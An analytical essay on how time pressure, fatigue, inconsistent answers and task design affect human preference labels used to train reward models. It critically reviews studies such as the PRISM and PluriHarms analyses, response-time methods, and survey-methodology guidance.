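If time pressure halves every gap between the reward model's scores, the model still ranks the responses in the same order. In the last stage of training, halving the gaps has the same effect as doubling the penalty β, so the developer could compensate by halving β.

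Hurry is unlikely to affect every pair equally, though. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A is long and technical, so hurried annotators barely take it in and beat chance only slightly when it is in the pair. B and C are short and easy to tell apart. With one choice of numbers for Xing's example, the results would be:

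A beats B: 55%

A beats C: 55%

B beats C: 73%

The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model still ranks B above A if annotators see each pair equally often. In that case, the model ranks responses by the sum of their win rates, which is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 for A and 0.45 + 0.73 = 1.18 for B. With C's score set to zero, B scores about 0.63 and A about 0.52. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order.

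Real votes show some of this inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena and found win rates that no single set of scores could reproduce. The misfit was small, and Xing acknowledges it could come from pooling different prompts and voters rather than uneven attention.

Even with only two responses, a shift between attributes can reverse their order. In a made-up example, response A's greater accuracy is worth 1.0 in reward and response B's greater fluency is worth 0.6.

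| Effect of hurry | Reward gap in A's favour | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 − 0.6 = +0.4 | 60% |
| Accuracy and fluency both count half as much | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 | 55% |
| Only accuracy counts half as much | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 48% |

Xing argues that people short of time rely on features that are quick to check, such as fluency, length and a confident tone. The paper takes this as a premise and does not test it in an experiment on hurried annotators.

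### Which qualities take longer to judge

The premise fits timing data from *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI answers to 300 questions about climate change. In 2023, three raters with relevant education scored each answer on eight qualities. Four concerned presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone), and four concerned knowledge (accuracy, specificity, completeness and how well the answer conveyed uncertainty). Raters generally spent longer on the knowledge qualities, even though they had already read the answer to judge its presentation.

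Raters, however, scored accuracy faster than the other three knowledge qualities. They may have found false statements easier to spot than missing ones, or they may have accepted whatever sounded right, since the instructions advised against extensive research. Low scores took longer to give than high ones, partly because raters had to say what was wrong. Answers generally scored lower on knowledge than on presentation, which could partly explain why knowledge took longer to rate.

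More time doesn't guarantee that raters will find a fault. Bulian and colleagues planted a fault in each of 30 answers, and a majority of raters identified the fault in only 60% of them. When raters also had critiques written by an AI model, the figure rose to 77%.

### How long a careful comparison takes

The time annotators need depends heavily on the task. In *HREF* (2024), screened annotators who compared two responses and could record a tie spent about three minutes on each pair. The students in *EstLLM* (2026) read pairs of two-turn conversations in Estonian and judged fluency, grammar, instruction-following and overall preference. They took a median of 2 hours 24 minutes to judge 24 pairs, or six minutes a pair. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* (2026) averaged 12 minutes, because they checked facts when necessary and wrote a reason for their preference on each of four criteria.

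At the hourly rates these projects paid, a comparison cost about $0.80 in *HREF* and $5 in *PRIMEAPE*, so a buyer who wants a hundred thousand comparisons has a financial reason to set the shorter time. Three minutes could be enough to form an overall impression, but it is a quarter of the time the *PRIMEAPE* annotators used.

A time limit long enough for scoring single responses may be too short for comparing two. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers took longer to compare two documents than to grade one, once reading time was included.

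Some projects set a minimum time instead, to catch people who click without reading. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) required an average of at least 20 seconds per text, which the researchers estimated was enough for a fast reader to read half of a typical text. This rule would catch random clicking, but not workers who read the first half of each text and guessed the rest.

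### Experiments with time limits

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes for a task that requires careful reading. Participants played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They wrote an essay based on seven documents, including a government brochure, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. Some had a chatbot throughout, some had it only early or late in the task, and some never had it. Afterwards, everyone judged how relevant and trustworthy each document was and which side it took. These are the results for people without the chatbot:

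| Measure | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments of the documents | 36.9% | 45.3% |
| Correct judgments of trustworthiness | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Correct answers about facts in the documents | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| Valid arguments in the essay | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Difference between arguments for and against | 2.5 | 4.4 |

Across all the groups, people with more time judged the documents significantly more accurately. Some of the improvement may have come from reading more documents, because unread documents counted as wrong answers. Preference labels could become less accurate in a similar way if the timer runs out before the annotator finishes reading the second response.

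Zhi and colleagues also suggest that long independent thought can entrench one-sided reasoning, because the difference between the number of arguments for and against grew with more time. But the total number of arguments grew too. The difference was 82% of the total in the 10-minute group and 86% in the 30-minute group, so the essays were about equally one-sided.

Extra time improved essays much less for people who had the chatbot from the start. The essay score rose from 3.5 to 4.7 with the chatbot throughout, while it rose from 2.8 to 5.8 without it. If the same applies to annotators who see an AI critique before forming their own view, a longer time limit may improve their judgments less than the developer expects.

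An earlier study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), found little benefit from giving crowd workers slightly more time to judge answers about a passage. The limit was initially 60 seconds, and several workers who also had to read arguments for the answers complained that they didn't have time. The researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the next batch, and accuracy rose only slightly. After trying 120 seconds, they concluded that reading time was probably not the main reason for these workers' results. People may need far more than an extra half-minute to search a difficult passage properly.

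Both experiments used questions with known answers, which makes accuracy easy to measure. Neither collected preferences between chatbot replies, so they can't show how far a timer shifts preference labels towards longer or more fluent replies. A direct test would have annotators judge pairs of replies under different time limits, including some pairs in which the more polished reply has a mistake that takes a minute to find.

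### What response times add to a label

The hurried annotator and the tired annotator in the drift-diffusion table both pick the better response 68% of the time, so labels alone can't distinguish them, but their decision times differ by a factor of four. Several research groups have therefore proposed recording how long each choice takes and using it in training.

Sawarni and colleagues use response times to measure strong preferences more precisely. With a set to 1, people choose the better response 98.2% of the time when v is 2 and 99.8% of the time when v is 3. It would take a very large number of labels to tell these apart. The average decision time, however, falls from 0.48 to 0.33. Dividing the average choice (counting +1 for one response and −1 for the other) by the average time recovers v directly:

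tanh(av) ÷ (a × tanh(av) / v) = v / a

The method estimated rewards more accurately from choices and response times than from choices alone, including on a large collection of AI-generated images. But the tests used choices and response times simulated with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so they don't show that it would work with real annotators.

Response times could also help when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer A (v = 1) and 40% strongly prefer B (v = −2), again with a = 1. A wins 54% of the choices, but the average preference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, which favours B. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together can recover this average even if each anonymous annotator answers only once. The method was tested on 13,793 real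 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. It scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone, where 1 means a perfect match with the direction of people's average preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also uses response times, to adapt a reward model to people whose preferences it has not seen.

The main version of Echenique and colleagues' method assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which is probably false under time pressure. The hurried annotator in the table takes 0.54 units of time on average. If a developer looked only at that time and assumed this person was as cautious as the unhurried one, they would infer a v of about 2.8 instead of 0.5. Someone rushing to meet a quota would therefore appear to have very strong opinions and would influence the average more than a careful annotator.

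Reading time can also obscure how hard a choice was. In a perceptual experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so harder choices took longer. People can see two bars at a glance, but they probably spend most of a three-minute comparison of chatbot replies reading. A comparison with a long reply could therefore look like a close call just because it takes longer to read.

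*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) tested real response times as a guide to the strength of a preference, using MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared AI-written texts. Times were compared only within the same worker and among texts of similar length. In simulations, the method had used response times to match ordinary training with 61–83% of the data, but it performed poorly with MultiPref's real times. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these times were hard to interpret because workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Agreement among the four people who labelled each pair was a much better guide to the strength of a preference, and using it raised the score on a standard test of reward models by 3 percentage points.

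Response times are easy to record but hard to interpret. They may be more informative in a task with one question and short replies than in one with several criteria and a comment box.

### Fatigue

Tired annotators may slow down, as in the table, or stop caring and answer sooner, which would look like hurrying. Practice can also make people both faster and more accurate. Gradual changes like the one in the tweet labels are therefore hard to interpret.

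Fatigue affects how annotators judge both responses in a pair, so it should mostly shrink the reward gap. It could still favour one response if tired annotators skim the longer one or judge by formatting. It can also distort comparisons between batches. If annotators always judge an old model's responses in the morning and a new model's in the evening, the evening preferences will look weaker even if the differences in quality are the same. Randomising the order would spread the fatigue across both models.

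The *EstLLM* students spent well over two hours on 24 pairs, so even a small batch can mean a long session. Katya, the former journalist whose briefing began on a Sunday evening, may have been tired before she labelled anything.

### What workers report about task times

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 in-depth interviews. Among the workers who receive an "average estimated time" for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

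Pay may also encourage people to work quickly or while tired. The workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Workers who have waited for hours without pay have a good reason to keep going when tasks arrive at night.

A union that campaigns for better conditions published these figures, and dissatisfied workers may have been more willing to take part. With 160 respondents, the survey can't establish how common short task times are across the industry. It also covers data work in general, so some of the complaints may concern tasks other than comparing responses.

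Workers can reliably report their own conditions, such as whether they had time to open a link, which a developer's published instructions won't reveal. But their reports can't establish how many labels would have been different with more time, or whether the mistakes favoured longer responses. Workers may also complain about a limit that does little harm, or fail to notice one that does a lot. In the 2022 reading experiment, workers complained about the limit, but relaxing it barely improved their accuracy. Zhi and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's ratings of their own critical thinking varied only slightly between groups whose essays differed greatly.

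Poor labels may also result from a lack of training. In the same survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. An annotator without training in chemistry may still have to guess when judging a chemistry answer, even with five more minutes.

### When quick judgments are useful

A developer could reply that annotators who skim may predict users' reactions better than annotators who spend 12 minutes checking facts, because users are in a hurry too. This is reasonable when the goal is prediction, such as finding out which of two opening sentences makes people keep reading.

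A time limit for annotators has to reproduce the user's situation, which takes more than matching the number of seconds a user spends. A user skims one reply to their own question and can stop once they have what they need. In the same time, an annotator has to understand a stranger's request and read two replies, so they may judge by length when the user would have gone straight to the one relevant line.

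Quick labels are also a poor guide to what users will think later. Someone with a kidney infection might at first like a confident reply recommending clove oil, but think very differently after a week without treatment. If the developer wants to know whether the advice was good, or is deciding what a chatbot should tell sick people, annotators need enough time to check the advice, even if patients will read it quickly.

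## Repeated judgments in existing preference datasets

Annotators who have plenty of time may still have no view on which reply is better. Asking them again is one way to find out. Someone who chooses the warm reply to the panicking presenter on Monday and the blunt one on Thursday may have had no preference on either day. Philip Converse described this pattern in 1964 in opinion surveys, where people's answers on several political issues had little relation to those they had given to the same questions months earlier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF data also contain such answers, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine people's labels.

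### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types, each with its own warning signs.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | How to check | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Ask the same question again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask again in different words | Improve the task and interpret with caution |
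| Measurement artifact | Careless reading, confusion about the scale or another failure of the task | Reverse the order of the responses; look for scores that make no sense | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | See whether the answer survives the other checks | Use it for training |

They also suggest checking whether people take the same position on related items. For example, someone who dislikes a chatbot giving its opinion on abortion might also be expected to dislike it giving one on gun control.

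The basic measure is the share of repeated items that a person answers the same way. With two options, random clicking gives the same answer 50% of the time. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues count two scores as the same if they are within 15 points of each other.

A low share of matching answers doesn't prove that someone has no preference. A person who would choose response A 75% of the time has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. But that person would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), not far above the 50% expected from random clicking. To tell a non-attitude from a constructed preference, Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also consider whether the content gives anyone a reason to prefer one response.

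### One greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

Some people in the PRISM survey sent a chatbot the same message more than once and got the same reply. One of them wrote "Hello" and scored the reply, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 the first time and 15 the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues started with 136 pairs in which one person's scores for near-identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. The response was also the same in only 65 of these pairs, and in 44 of those it came from the same model. They read these 44 pairs and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. For example, someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, which they classified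 as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They classified scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that just repeated the prompt as a measurement artifact.

We can't tell from these numbers how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the 44 pairs for being inconsistent, and the 25 cases are 57% of those pairs. They don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores, so the 44 could come from 60 repeats or 600. The pairs may not all be independent either, because the three greeting scores alone make three pairs, which differ by 40, 50 and 90 points.

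Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence that their types capture a real distinction is also partly circular. All 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, ended up as non-attitudes, as did seven of the eight factual pairs, but none of the other 18 did. The researchers had classified the pairs partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so greetings were almost bound to become non-attitudes.

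The other replies on the screen might explain some of the changes. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRISM participants ranked four models at each turn. A plain greeting could deserve 100 beside three broken replies and 10 beside three friendlier ones. In the *SAM Audio* experiment, too, an extract got a lower score when it appeared beside a better one. The earlier conversation could also matter, since "You're welcome" may seem gracious after good advice and irritating after bad advice. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report what else was on the screen or how much time separated the repeats.

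### How often scores differed

The main results include 683 pairs of PRISM judgments, where each pair came from one person and had near-identical prompts. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs, or 19.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median person was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. Both figures could be correct for the same data. For example, if one person has eight consistent pairs and two others have one inconsistent pair each, only 20% of the pairs are inconsistent, but the median person's rate is 100%.

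More likely, the two figures describe different sets of pairs. In an appendix, 43,933 PRISM pairs meet the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent. The 56.4% median fits this larger set much better, as does the average difference of 23.7 points that Ghafouri and colleagues report for the 683 pairs. If four fifths of the 683 differences were below 15 points, the remaining 136 would have to average at least 59 points to produce that average, but the 44 exact repeats among them averaged 35.

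The larger set probably consists mostly of different responses to the same prompt. The PRISM data that Chen and colleagues used contained 29,347 rated responses from 1,396 people, the same number of people as in the larger set. With four responses to each prompt, that would be about 7,300 prompts with six pairs each, or about 44,000 pairs. People in the larger set were also slightly more inconsistent when prompts were nearly identical (54.9%) than when they were loosely similar (51.6%), which would be strange if the figures measured consistency.

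If this explanation is right, the 56.4% mostly reflects people scoring different responses differently, as they should. The 19.9% has the same problem to a lesser extent, since just over half of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved two different responses.

### Similar prompts in different words

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three equivalent.

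| Subject of both prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| All three pairs | | 16.7% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret differences this large as constructed preferences, because the person seems to have reacted to the wording instead of the underlying request.

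However, the prompts may not be equivalent. One reactor prompt asks how to override the controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but the second may sound more like an engineering problem. In the security pair, only one prompt says that the weaknesses should not be exploited. Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason for a lower rating. They acknowledge that a single researcher made these judgments.

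There is also no baseline for how much ratings would have varied if the wording had stayed the same. If each rating of a prompt shifted at random from day to day with a standard deviation of 18 points, about 24% of repeated ratings would differ by more than 30 points, the same share as for the reactor prompts. The 15-point gap between the two reactor averages is better evidence that the wording mattered, since random shifts would mostly cancel out across 91 people.

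The 35.7% inconsistency rate that Ghafouri and colleagues report for PluriHarms as a whole is too high, because it includes differences they expected. In each of the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful. People rated that prompt at least 16 points higher in about 106 cases, which seem to account for over 40% of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent. A stricter and more useful count is 78 cases out of 673, or 11.6%, made up of the 47 large differences between equivalent prompts and 31 cases where someone rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

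### Are consistent people harsher?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with average harm ratings, and the researchers conclude that unstable judgments make the data more permissive.

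This finding doesn't use repeated judgments or the pairs of similar prompts. AI models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings within a theme are no more alike than a random selection of their ratings. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones will have a higher ratio, and so look less consistent, than someone who rates them all 90.

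People who score everything near 100 might also look consistent because the scale ends there. The ratio partly corrects for this, because random sets of such a person's ratings would vary just as little. But it doesn't account for people who are harsh only about harmful prompts, as this made-up example shows. The strict person rates each weapons prompt 30 points higher than the permissive one does, up to the limit of 100.

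| | Permissive person | Strict person |
|---|---|---|
| Five prompts about weapons | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 70, 80, 90, 100, 100 |
| Five harmless prompts | 10 each | 10 each |
| Variance within the weapons theme | 250 | 170 |
| Variance across all ten prompts | 806 | 1,766 |
| Inconsistency | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The strict person's inconsistency is only a third as high, though nothing here suggests that their opinions are more stable. Without the limit of 100 it would be 0.13, so the end of the scale explains a small part of the difference. Most of the difference arises because the strict person rates weapons and harmless prompts further apart, which increases the variance of the random sets. The link between consistency and harshness could therefore come largely from the formula. Ghafouri and colleagues report no test of this in their appendices. One test would be to ask people to rate identical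 prompts twice, including some in the middle of the scale.

The changed verdicts are also hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators at random and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The researchers don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%, but they add up to 28, which is about 18.6% of 150 prompts. If they calculated it that way, keeping only the more consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts.

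Choosing annotators by harshness alone would also change verdicts on prompts near the cut-off of 50, and splitting the group at random might too. The study includes neither comparison, and it has no independent standard to show that the new verdicts were better.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that statisticians already have models that allow for unreliable annotators and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such models treat every problem as noise, while the four types of answer need to be handled differently. A non-attitude should be left out, but a developer can learn something from a constructed preference about how people react to a particular wording. This is a good reason to keep the types separate when deciding how to fix a task. Their other reply, that ordinary noise models can't easily account for a bias towards permissive ratings, is weaker because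 it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

Another objection is that people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, but they don't report an analysis of this. They also point out that inconsistency varied with content and wording, but people may pay less attention to greetings than to political questions, and they may misread technical prompts more often. Age, politics, education and other traits explained very little of the variation in inconsistency, which counts against blaming a particular group and means a developer couldn't use these traits to screen annotators.

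They argue that repeating a small share of items would be enough to reveal serious problems, which would keep the cost down. That is plausible, but the case for spending the money is incomplete because, as they say, it "remains an open empirical question" whether filtering or weighting labels by these checks improves reward models. Removing inconsistent annotators could even make a reward model worse if it mainly removed people who were more permissive or who distinguished more carefully between prompts.

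### Separating people, items and chance

To interpret a changed answer, a developer needs to know what else varies in the data. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe a label as the result of several parts. In its simplest form, their model of annotator i judging item j on occasion t is

label = μ_j + δ_ij + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

μ_j is the value that people share for the item, and δ_ij is how this annotator's interpretation differs from it. β_j is the item's difficulty, which affects everyone, and ρ_i is the annotator's general tendency, such as strictness. The last term, σ_ijt, is situational error on that occasion. For choices between categories, the sum determines the probability of each answer. The table shows what data a developer would need to estimate each part.

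| Part | Example | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value and item difficulty | A vague prompt makes everyone undervalue a good reply | Several annotators per item, plus an outside standard to tell the two apart |
| General tendency | One annotator scores everything 10 points low | Many items that the same annotators all judge |
| Own interpretation | One annotator thinks a "helpful" reply to this prompt should be comforting | Several annotators per item, each judging it more than once |
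| Situational error | A tired annotator misses a sentence | The same annotator judging the same item more than once |

When each person judges each item only once, researchers cannot separate a person's interpretation from situational error. If Ana scores a reply 80 and Ben scores it 40, Ben may dislike the reply or may have misread it. Chew and colleagues warn that these sources of variation can be confused with each other when a dataset has few annotators, few repeats or little overlap in the items people judge.

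Repeats make the calculation simple. Half the average squared difference between people's first and second scores estimates the variance due to situational error. Suppose three repeats differ by 10, 20 and 30 points:

(10² + 20² + 30²) / (2 × 3) = 233

If different people's scores for the same reply have a variance of 600, situational error accounts for about 39% of it, and lasting differences between people account for the rest. The calculation has to include repeated scores that matched, because using only inconsistent pairs, like the 44 from PRISM, would make people look much less reliable than they are.

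Chew and colleagues tested their framework on 500 items that asked whether one statement follows from another. Four annotators labelled each item and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether their own and one another's explanations made sense. When "error" meant departing from the consensus, errors varied more across items than across annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. When it meant that annotators later rejected their own explanation, errors varied far more across annotators than across items (1.19 against 0.05). A developer using only the first definition might rewrite difficult items, while one using only the second might retrain annotators.

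Four people are too few to show how much annotators differ in general. The study also had no true repeats of the original task. Its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same label, one of which takes the later check into account. The standard deviation of 0.22 between the trials therefore doesn't measure how much people's answers change from one occasion to the next.

Researchers can learn something about interpretation without repeated judgments if many items share a feature. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed existing datasets of harmful language in which many people had judged overlapping sets of texts. In one dataset, with 262 annotators, hateful words affected older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's. This group difference can't show whether one person's unusual label was a considered view or a slip.

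### What the labels reward

Repeated judgments test whether annotators are consistent (reliability), but not whether they are judging what the developer intended (validity). An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "comforting" will still give consistent answers on repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

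Movva and colleagues developed a method for identifying what annotators prefer from their labels. They convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. An AI model reads five pairs in which a feature is prominent and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another AI model checks the description on 300 further pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's predicted chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

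They applied this to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 points |
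| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |

These patterns are evidence against PRISM labels being mostly non-attitudes. If people had answered at random, nothing about the responses would predict their choices, but a reward model trained on PRISM scored 0.72 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. However, Movva and colleagues compared only the best- and worst-ranked of the four responses, so labels for close pairs could still include many non-attitudes.

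A pattern in the labels doesn't necessarily reflect a preference, though. Community Alignment's annotators seem to dislike responses that mention sustainability, yet 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the request. For instance, someone asked for help building a website and got advice on renewable energy. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability even when a user wants to hear about it. The method finds correlations, so it can identify this risk but can't prove why people chose as they did.

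On average, the features achieved only about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, and just 30% on Anthropic's data. Much of what those annotators rewarded may depend on the prompt or on details that the method doesn't capture.

The same approach can show lasting differences between people. In the Community Alignment dataset, many annotators judged enough pairs for Movva and colleagues to estimate each person's preferences. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A developer who saw only the disagreement might mistake it for noise, although each group could be quite consistent.

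Movva and colleagues, unlike Ghafouri and colleagues, tested whether acting on their findings changes a reward model. In Chatbot Arena, users often voted for a response that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and scores on other tests did not clearly change.

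Movva and colleagues made the reward model safer by reversing users' labels, not by measuring their preferences more accurately. If those users would have voted the same way again, a consistency check would have left all of those labels unchanged.

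## Practices that would make preference data more defensible

A developer can defend reversing users' votes as a safety policy, but it also has to defend the labels it does not change. Preference data are defensible if a critic can find out what question annotators answered, why the developer chose that question, and whether another reasonable design would have changed the answers. Defensible labels can still be mistaken, but critics can then dispute the question that annotators actually answered.

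### Advice from survey researchers

Pollsters have worked on similar problems for decades, and *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) applies their findings to labelling. It describes four steps in answering a survey question: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment, and fitting that judgment to one of the available answers. An annotator comparing the two replies to the panicking presenter could go wrong at any step. They may take "helpful" to mean "calming", forget what the first reply advised, judge on a vague impression, or find no button for "equally good".

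Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend writing questions that a US eighth-grader, aged about 13, could read. They also recommend putting definitions in the question itself, because survey respondents often skip instructions and don't click on links. OpenAI's screen for InstructGPT instead put extra information about three of its questions behind links or pop-ups. Survey researchers may also spend weeks interviewing people about how they understand a draft, then try it on a small group before launch. This advice is sensible, but Eckman, Plank and Kreuter knew of no research on how wording or reading level affects labels.

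A lecture by Eckman (2025), *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, gives six recommendations: recruit many different labellers, pay them adequately, simplify the instructions, simplify the instrument, test both, and document everything. A 2026 course of the same name by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter adds random ordering, several annotators per item, and records of how long people take and what they revise. It also raises the maximum reading level by two years, to tenth grade, so the exact figure seems to be a matter of judgment.

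Neither list includes running a second version of the task alongside the first. A pilot with a few annotators can reveal a confusing question, but it is far too small to detect a shift of several percentage points.

AI researchers have proposed standard ways to document datasets, such as data statements, datasheets and "nutrition labels". Eckman, Plank and Kreuter want developers to release the task wording, the labelling instructions (including examples and test questions) and information about the labellers. US pollsters already do something similar. Members of a scheme that the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) launched in 2014 disclose their question wording, question order, recruitment and weighting.

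Polling companies in the scheme have outperformed those outside it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter suggest that willingness to disclose is a sign of good work. If so, the comparison is a reason to trust companies that disclose, but it doesn't show that disclosure would improve a bad poll.

### Four criteria for judging labels

AAPOR also commissioned *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four criteria for judging uses of AI in survey research, such as sorting written answers into categories. Reiter and colleagues adopted these criteria for their study of AI annotators. The last column below is an inference about how the criteria would apply to human preference labels.

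| Criterion | Question | Possible check on preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Do the labels measure what the developer intended? | Ask annotators to explain a sample of their choices |
| Performance | How well do they match a suitable standard? | Compare them with expert labels, where experts know better |
| Sensitivity | Do they survive reasonable changes to the task? | Give the same pairs to comparable annotators under a second design |
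| Reliability | Does the same task give the same answers again? | Show some pairs to the same annotators twice |

Rothschild and colleagues put validity first, because a high score means little if the system was doing the wrong task. They don't set a universal threshold, but they want researchers to choose their own before relying on the results. Otherwise a developer who gets 68% agreement can decide afterwards that 65% was good enough.

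Performance is the hardest criterion to apply to preferences. A pharmacist's judgment is a good standard for a question about doses, but nobody has an equivalent for how much sympathy a nervous speaker should get. Agreement with the company's own researchers is a suitable measure only if the annotators' job is to apply company policy.

Reliability and sensitivity to task design need separate tests. Reiter and colleagues argue from their results with AI annotators that repeating one design cannot replace testing a second.

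Rothschild and colleagues also suggest processing a fixed reference set at intervals to detect gradual changes. A developer with a six-week labelling contract could include the same 100 pairs in the first and last weeks to see whether revised instructions had changed the labels.

### Survey rules written for legal disputes

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the US government to write rules for assessing the damage from oil spills. Some of that damage falls on people who never visit a coastline but value its existence, and the only available way to put a price on it was contingent valuation, which surveys people using hypothetical questions. In the early 1990s, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel led by two Nobel-winning economists, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether these surveys were reliable enough to use in court.

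Critics of the surveys pointed to a study in which people would pay as much on average to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. The critics suspected that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. The wording may have contributed, because the survey described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the bird population and 200,000 as "about 2%", which could have made the programmes seem similar.

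*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) found many of the criticisms plausible but rejected the claim that the surveys contained no useful information. It concluded that a good survey could be "the starting point" for a court's assessment of damages. Under its guidelines, researchers should pretest the questionnaire and any photographs, let people decline to answer the main question, and ask those who decline why. They should publish the exact wording and order of the questions and archive the data. If possible, both sides in a lawsuit should approve the main features of the survey before it begins.

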